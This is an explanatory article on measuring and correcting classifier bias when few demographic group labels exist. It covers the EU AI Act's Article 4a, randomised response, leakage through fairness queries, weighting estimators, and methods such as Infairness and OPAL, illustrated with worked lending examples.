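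Celis and colleagues tested their correction on data with wrong labels for 30% of one sex and 10% of the other. The table shows accuracy and the ratio of the lower group's positive prediction rate to the higher group's, where 1 means demographic parity. Both fairness constraints had a target ratio of at least 0.9.

| Training | Adult | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 80%, 0.31 | 67%, 0.78 |
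| Constraint on recorded groups | 76%, 0.68 | 67%, 0.79 |
| Corrected constraint | 76%, 0.85 | 63%, 0.86 |

On Adult, the correction improved fairness without lowering accuracy any further than the uncorrected constraint did. On COMPAS, it lowered accuracy by four percentage points. The ratios for both constraints varied considerably on Adult. The researchers describe measuring these ratios on test data with the same kind of errors, which would tend to make the groups look more alike. They also gave the method the exact error rates.

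### The law in December 2026

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of special categories of personal data. These include racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs, health and sexual orientation, according to the notes to Article 4a on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Sex and age are not on the list, so the GDPR's ordinary rules apply to them. A bank needs an exception to use data on ethnicity, such as explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

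The AI Act provides a legal basis of the second kind. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (Van Bekkum, 2024) examined the original provision, Article 10(5), which covered only providers of high-risk AI systems. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) replaced it with Article 4a, which also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, as well as providers and users of other AI systems. The change took effect on 27 July (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026).

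Article 4a permits such processing only exceptionally and where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The organisation must meet six conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
2. Technical measures limit reuse and protect privacy, for instance by replacing names with codes.
3. Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
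4. No other party receives or gains access to the data.
5. The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
6. Its records explain why it needed this data and why other data would not have been enough.

A small annotation budget fits the strict necessity requirement better than collecting everyone's ethnicity does. But the fourth condition could make it difficult to use outside annotators or a model hosted by another company. The fifth limits the reuse of labels, one of the advantages of random annotation. Article 4a also does not require the additional organisations it covers to look for bias.

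The same amendment postponed the main obligations for many high-risk systems, including those for credit assessment. According to its recitals, Article 4a should apply without this delay so that providers can prepare. Changes to the GDPR were still proposals in November, when the German news site netzpolitik.org covered them as *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026).

In the United States, lenders generally may not ask applicants about race or sex, but the law provides for demographic records in mortgage lending. A credit card company therefore usually cannot collect group labels by asking its customers, although, as Mozannar and colleagues point out, it still has to prove that its decisions do not discriminate. Unless an exception applies, it may have to infer the labels from names and addresses, with the errors described above.

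### Who gets asked

When a selection rule targets a disadvantaged group, members of that group are asked for sensitive data more often than other people. Suppose a bank has 10,000 customers, of whom 500 belong to an ethnic minority, and it asks 300 customers about their ethnicity. If it chooses them at random, every customer has a 3% chance of being asked. If it uses an active rule and half the customers selected belong to the minority, it asks 150 minority customers and 150 others. A minority customer then has a 30% chance of being asked and any other customer a 1.6% chance, so the bank is about 19 times as likely to ask a minority customer.

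The people who bear this burden may benefit from a fairer classifier, but they face more risk if the data leak. The request can reveal that the bank has guessed their ethnicity. Limiting how often the rule may target one guessed subgroup would spread the burden more evenly, but the rule would find fewer of that subgroup's members.

People who decline to state their group can also bias the results. In the introductory example, the lender's classifier approved 48 of the 80 women who repaid, a true positive rate of 0.60. If 75% of the approved women answer a question about their sex but only 25% of the rejected women do, the lender gets answers from 36 approved and 8 rejected women and estimates the rate as 36/44, or 0.82. Mozannar and colleagues show that the estimate remains reliable in large samples if, among people with the same group and outcome, willingness to answer is unrelated to the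 classifier's decision. Women could then answer less often than men without biasing the estimated true positive rates, although the lender would have data on fewer women.

### Privatised group labels

Randomised response protects people by adding errors deliberately. Each person reports their real group with probability $\pi$ and otherwise reports another one. For two groups,

$$\pi = \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}},$$

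where a smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy. At $\varepsilon=2.2$, 10% of the answers are false, just as in the example where the gap shrank to 0.16. At $\varepsilon=1$, 27% are false, a gap of 0.20 between equal groups appears as 0.09, and 200 answers are worth about 43 truthful ones.

Mozannar and colleagues train a classifier on such answers in two steps. They first make it approximately fair for the reported groups, then adjust its predictions using error rates corrected for the false answers. On the Adult dataset, the second step reduced the gap between men and women at every level of privacy tested. It also lowered accuracy, though by less when privacy was weaker.

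The method suits large datasets better than small budgets. The researchers' guarantee for measuring the equalized odds gap requires at least

$$n \ge \frac{8\ln(8k/\gamma)}{q}$$

answers, where $k$ is the number of groups, $q$ the share of the rarest subgroup and $1-\gamma$ the confidence level. With two groups, 95% confidence and a subgroup as rare as CelebA's blond men, that is about 5,400. Randomised response also makes it harder to search for a rare group, since a developer cannot tell whether a reported member is a real one.

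### Limits on fairness queries

Some companies let a compliance team hold the group labels and tell the model's developers only how large the gap between groups is. *Can Querying for Bias Leak Protected Attributes?* (Hamman, Chen and Dutta, 2023) shows that the gap alone can still reveal a person's group. A developer can submit two classifiers that differ only in whether they approve one particular customer. With 200 women and 600 men, approving one more woman raises the women's approval rate by 0.005, while one more man raises the men's by 0.0017, so the change in the gap reveals the customer's sex. By combining many such queries, a developer can work out everyone's group, and needs fewer queries when one group is much smaller than the other.

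As a defence, Hamman and colleagues add random noise to each answer, in an amount that depends on the group sizes and the number of queries. For the 800 customers above and a strong privacy setting of $\varepsilon=1$, their formula gives a median error of 0.04 for a single query about the demographic parity gap, while a standard method that ignores the actual group sizes would give about 0.35. In a test on 100 people from Adult, the noise kept the researchers from reconstructing the group labels, but they used $\varepsilon=100$, which formally guarantees almost no privacy.

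The noise grows quickly with the number of queries. With 30 queries at $\varepsilon=1$, the median error of each answer would be about 30, although the gap cannot exceed 1. A compliance team could therefore answer one question about a finished classifier fairly accurately, but its answers would be too noisy to guide a loop like APOD's, which needs a new measurement after every annotation, so the team would have to run the loop itself.

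## Measuring bias when few group labels exist

A developer who trains a classifier with few group labels also needs group labels to measure its bias. Published experiments usually avoid this problem by using datasets that already record everyone's group. On Adult, for example, Wang and colleagues trained with about 30 group labels, but calculating the exact equalized odds gap requires the sex of all of the roughly 15,000 people in their test set. A developer who can afford only a few hundred labels can't measure bias this way.

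### Choosing the final model with guessed groups

Wang and colleagues choose among APOD's saved heads using guessed group labels for the validation set. This choice can be wrong if the attribute predictor is more accurate for one outcome than for the other.

Suppose two heads are equally accurate. Among people who repaid, a quarter of each guessed group is actually of the other sex, so the measured gap is half the real one. Among defaulters, only 5% of each guessed group is of the other sex, so the measured gap is 90% of the real one.

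| Head | Real true positive rate gap | Real false positive rate gap | Real equalized odds gap | Measured equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| B | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

APOD would keep head A, although head B is fairer.

Errors in predicted group labels can hide a gap completely if they are related to the classifier's decisions. Suppose the classifier approves 60 of 100 women who repaid and 90 of 100 men who repaid, a gap of 0.30. If the group predictor mistakes 20 of the refused women for men, the measured rates are 60/80 for women and 90/120 for men. Both are 0.75, so the gap disappears. A larger validation set would not help, because the predictor would make the same kind of error on the additional people.

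A safer approach is to buy real group labels for a random sample of the validation set. The labels cost the same for 30 heads as for one, since a person's group does not depend on which head makes the decision. But the selected head's gap will tend to look smaller than it is, because the developer selected it partly for a gap that was small by chance on that sample. An unbiased final measurement requires group labels for people outside the sample.

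### Inverse-probability weighting

Reusing the people annotated during active selection to measure the gap would save labels but bias the estimate, because the classifier has trained on these people and the selection rule does not produce a representative sample. Weighting can correct only the second problem, so the following example assumes a finished classifier and new annotations.

In the introductory example, 480 of the 800 borrowers repaid. Suppose the lender selects each refused repayer for annotation with probability 1/2 and each approved repayer with probability 1/12. Inverse-probability weighting, the same idea as the importance weighting from earlier, counts each person selected with probability 1/12 as 12 people. The table shows the average result.

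| | Approved women | Refused women | Approved men | Refused men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All who repaid | 48 | 32 | 360 | 40 |
| Annotated | 4 | 16 | 30 | 20 |
| Weight | 12 | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| Weighted count | 48 | 32 | 360 | 40 |

Without weights, the true positive rates would be 4/20 = 0.20 for women and 30/50 = 0.60 for men, a gap of 0.40. The weighted estimate for group $a$ is

$$\widehat{\text{TPR}}_a = \frac{\sum_{i \in S_a} \hat{y}_i/\pi_i}{\sum_{i \in S_a} 1/\pi_i},$$

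where $S_a$ contains the annotated members of the group who repaid, $\hat{y}_i$ is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, and $\pi_i$ is the selection probability. This gives 0.60 for women and 0.90 for men, so the gap is 0.30, as it should be.

The weights correct the bias, but the estimate is still noisy. If the sample had included three approved women instead of four, the estimate for women would have fallen from 0.60 to 36/68, or 0.53. The standard error of the gap is about 0.12, only slightly lower than the 0.14 from 70 repayers chosen at random.

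This correction does not work with the max-min rule, which always selects the farthest candidate. Everyone else has no chance of selection, so weighting the selected people cannot account for them. For instance, if the lender annotated only refused borrowers, the estimated true positive rate would be zero for both sexes, whatever the weights.

### Correcting predictions with a few true labels

A weighted sample ignores what a model can guess about everyone else. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, start from cheap guesses for every example and use a few expensive labels to correct them. They estimate an average, such as how often one chatbot's answers beat another's. The missing label is an expensive rating $H$ from a person or a strong model, and the cheap rating $G$ comes from a weaker model. The method does not involve groups. For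 $T$ examples, the estimate is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[G_t + \frac{\xi_t}{\pi_t}(H_t-G_t)\right],$$

where $\pi_t$ is the probability of buying the expensive rating and $\xi_t$ is 1 if they buy it and 0 if they don't. The estimate is unbiased even if the cheap ratings are poor, but good cheap ratings make it more precise.

A lender could adapt the formula to missing group labels. Suppose the attribute predictor's probabilities add up to 40 women among the 408 approved repayers and 20 among the 72 refused ones. Using these counts alone, the lender would estimate women's true positive rate as 40/60, or 0.67. The lender then annotates 34 approved repayers and finds four women, where the probabilities add up to 3.33. Each annotated person represents 12 approved repayers, so the correction is 12 × (4 − 3.33) = 8, which raises the count to 48. The lender also annotates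 36 refused repayers and finds 16 women, where the probabilities add up to 10. Each annotated person here represents two refused repayers, so the correction is 2 × (16 − 10) = 12, which raises the count to 32. The corrected rate is 48/80 = 0.60.

Expensive ratings help most where the cheap ones are likely to be wrong. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore buy each expensive rating with a probability proportional to the square root of the cheap rating's expected squared error, up to a maximum of 1. In a comparison of GPT-4 with Claude 2.1, their method reached a typical error of 0.05 with about 40% of the budget that expensive ratings alone would have required. When the comparison included only the easiest and hardest examples, it needed about 50%.

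They had tuned these versions on comparisons between other chatbots. The gains were smaller when they instead used the first 200 expensive ratings for tuning. On the full set of comparisons, choosing examples actively saved fairly little beyond what buying expensive ratings at a constant rate did, so most of the saving came simply from using the cheap ratings.

### Semi-supervised fairness auditing

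Gao and Gronsbell (2026), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, estimate gaps between groups when the outcome label is missing. They know everyone's group and the classifier's score for each person, and have outcomes for a small random sample. Their method, Infairness, which they first released in May 2025, works as follows:

1. Within each group, use the labelled people to fit a model that predicts the outcome from the classifier's score and other information, such as age.
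2. Use this model to give every unlabelled person a probability of a positive outcome.
3. Calculate each group's error rates from these probabilities.

Suppose a medical classifier flags 4,000 of 10,000 unlabelled women as ill. If the average probability of illness is 0.70 among the flagged women and 0.20 among the other 6,000, the expected numbers of ill women in the two groups are 2,800 and 1,200. The estimated true positive rate is therefore 2,800/(2,800 + 1,200) = 0.70.

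The model in step 1 takes the classifier's decision as an input. This makes its average predicted probability match the observed share of positive outcomes, both among the labelled people the classifier flagged and among those it didn't. With enough labels, the estimated gap therefore approaches the real one even if the rest of the model is wrong. An earlier method without this safeguard could give precise but wrong estimates. In one simulation, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true gap only about 70% of the time with 400 labels, and less than 40% of the time with 1,000.

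Gao and Gronsbell tested Infairness on a depression classifier, using 872 labelled hospital patients and 28,766 unlabelled ones. Compared with using the labelled patients alone, it reduced the variance of the gaps between white and non-white patients by at least 43.5%, so it needed 43.5% fewer labels for the same precision. With 500 labelled chest X-rays, it reduced the variance of the true positive rate gap between men and women by 60.9%. They report a 56.3% reduction for the false positive rate gap, but their efficiency ratio of 1.97 implies about 49%.

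The labelled people must be a random sample, either overall or within each group. For other samples, Gao and Gronsbell recommend a correction such as inverse-probability weighting.

### Allocating labels across groups with OPAL

Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, also know everyone's group and buy outcome labels, but they choose whom to label. Their target is not a classifier's error gap but an odds ratio, which compares how common a disease is in two groups. OPAL (Optimized Policy for Allocation of Labels) sets labelling probabilities that minimise

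$$\sum_i \frac{c_i}{\pi_i} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i \pi_i \le B,$$

where $c_i$ estimates how much person $i$'s unknown outcome contributes to the variance of the odds ratio. If no probability reaches 1, the ideal $\pi_i$ is proportional to $\sqrt{c_i}$. OPAL then makes the probability a smooth function of the prediction's uncertainty within each group, so that one bad uncertainty estimate is less likely to produce an extreme weight.

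The value of $c_i$ is higher when the prediction is uncertain and when the group is small, because each member of a small group has more influence on the group's average. One of the datasets has heart diagnoses for 4,063 patients under 40 and 15,533 older ones. If all the predictions were equally uncertain, the ideal rule would make a younger patient about seven times as likely to be labelled as an older one, and the younger patients, who are about a fifth of the total, would get about two thirds of the labels.

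On these data, with budgets of about 2,000 to 3,900 labels, OPAL was nearly as precise as an estimate that used no predictions and a random sample three times as large. On a breast cancer dataset, with about 150 to 370 labels, OPAL still did better than the other methods, although the classifier missed many cases in the smaller group. On that dataset, simply labelling people in proportion to uncertainty had no real advantage over labelling the same number at random.

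Small budgets can also make confidence intervals unreliable. On a protein dataset, OPAL's 90% intervals sometimes contained the true value less than 90% of the time when the budget was below about 500 labels.

All these savings concern outcomes or ratings. For group labels, the saving would depend on how well the attribute predictor works.

### Methods that save predictions

Two methods from autumn 2026 reduce the number of queries to a classifier, but they do not reduce the number of group labels needed. In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) consider an outside auditor who knows everyone's group but has limited access to a company's classifier. Each query contains one person from each group, and the company reveals only the differences between the classifier's decisions. For a woman and a man, the answer is 1 if the classifier approves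 only the woman, −1 if it approves only the man and 0 if it treats them alike. The average answer over random pairs equals the difference in approval rates, which is −0.40 for the lender in the introduction.

A bias probe is a function that predicts the company's answers to the auditor's questions. The auditor starts with a set of possible probes, discards those that contradict the answers so far, and asks only about pairs on which the remaining probes disagree. In a version for companies that sometimes lie, the auditor asks about several similar pairs and uses the most common answer. The method measures demographic parity, so the auditor needs no outcome labels either. The method can't help a bank that doesn't know its customers' groups.

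Kher, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*, choose among several finished classifiers as new cases arrive. They see each person's group immediately and learn the outcome later. Each classifier $a$ has the utility

$$U_a = \rho_a - \lambda g_a - c_a,$$

where $\rho_a$ is its accuracy, $g_a$ its fairness gap, $c_a$ the cost of a prediction and $\lambda$ the importance of fairness. For each case, the method draws a plausible accuracy and gap for every classifier, based on the results so far, and queries only the classifier with the highest resulting utility. Classifiers with few results have more variable draws, so the method continues to try them occasionally. With five classifiers and 1,000 cases, it would use 1,000 predictions instead of 5,000, but still 1,000 group labels.

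A rare group makes the choice harder. In the researchers' bound on the total loss from choosing inferior classifiers, one of the fairness terms is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\pi_{\min}}$, where $\pi_{\min}$ is the smaller group's share. This term is about 3.2 times as large at a 5% share as at 50%. The method is also a poor fit for choosing among APOD's saved heads. Their predictions take almost no compute and group labels are scarce, so a developer would do better to run every head on each annotated person.

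### Splitting 500 annotations

Suppose a bank can buy 500 group labels to split between training and measurement, and wants to know the true positive rate gap of its final classifier. It draws the measurement sample at random from customers who repaid, one in six of whom are women. Suppose also that the classifier's true positive rates are 0.80 for women and 0.90 for men, however the bank splits the labels.

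The table shows the 95% confidence interval when the estimated gap is 0.10. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, using the formula from the discussion of random annotation. The last column shows the interval if half the people measured were women. The first row is a rough guide at best because it includes only eight women.

| Labels for training | Labels for measurement | Women in random sample | Interval, random sample | Interval, half women |
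|---|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | 50 | 8 | −0.19 to 0.39 | −0.10 to 0.30 |
| 400 | 100 | 17 | −0.10 to 0.30 | −0.04 to 0.24 |
| 250 | 250 | 42 | −0.03 to 0.23 | 0.01 to 0.19 |
| 100 | 400 | 67 | 0.00 to 0.20 | 0.03 to 0.17 |
| 0 | 500 | 83 | 0.01 to 0.19 | 0.04 to 0.16 |

With 100 random measurement labels, the bank could not tell whether the classifier strongly favours men or somewhat favours women. Even if the true positive rate were 0.90 for both sexes, the bank would need about 250 random labels to get an interval for the gap as narrow as −0.10 to 0.10. To measure the gap in false positive rates as well, it would need more labels, from customers who defaulted.

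A sample with equal numbers of women and men would measure bias about as precisely as a random sample 2.1 times as large. To approach this balance, the bank could give people predicted to be women a higher selection probability and then weight the results. The benefit would be smaller than in the table, because some predictions would be wrong and women misclassified as men would have large weights.

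The table doesn't show how much the training labels improve fairness. In step-by-step tests by Wang and colleagues, APOD's improvement levelled off within about 30 labels. If that holds for the bank's data, it would be reasonable to use 100 to 200 labels for training and the rest for measurement. If the classifier were trained without group labels, all 500 could be used for measurement.

The bank could also use every label for both training and measurement by dividing the 500 people into two random halves, training a classifier on each half and measuring it on the other. If all 500 came from customers who repaid, the average of the two gaps would be about as precise as the estimate in the last row of the table. However, that average would describe two classifiers trained with 250 group labels each, and a final classifier trained with all 500 could have a different gap.
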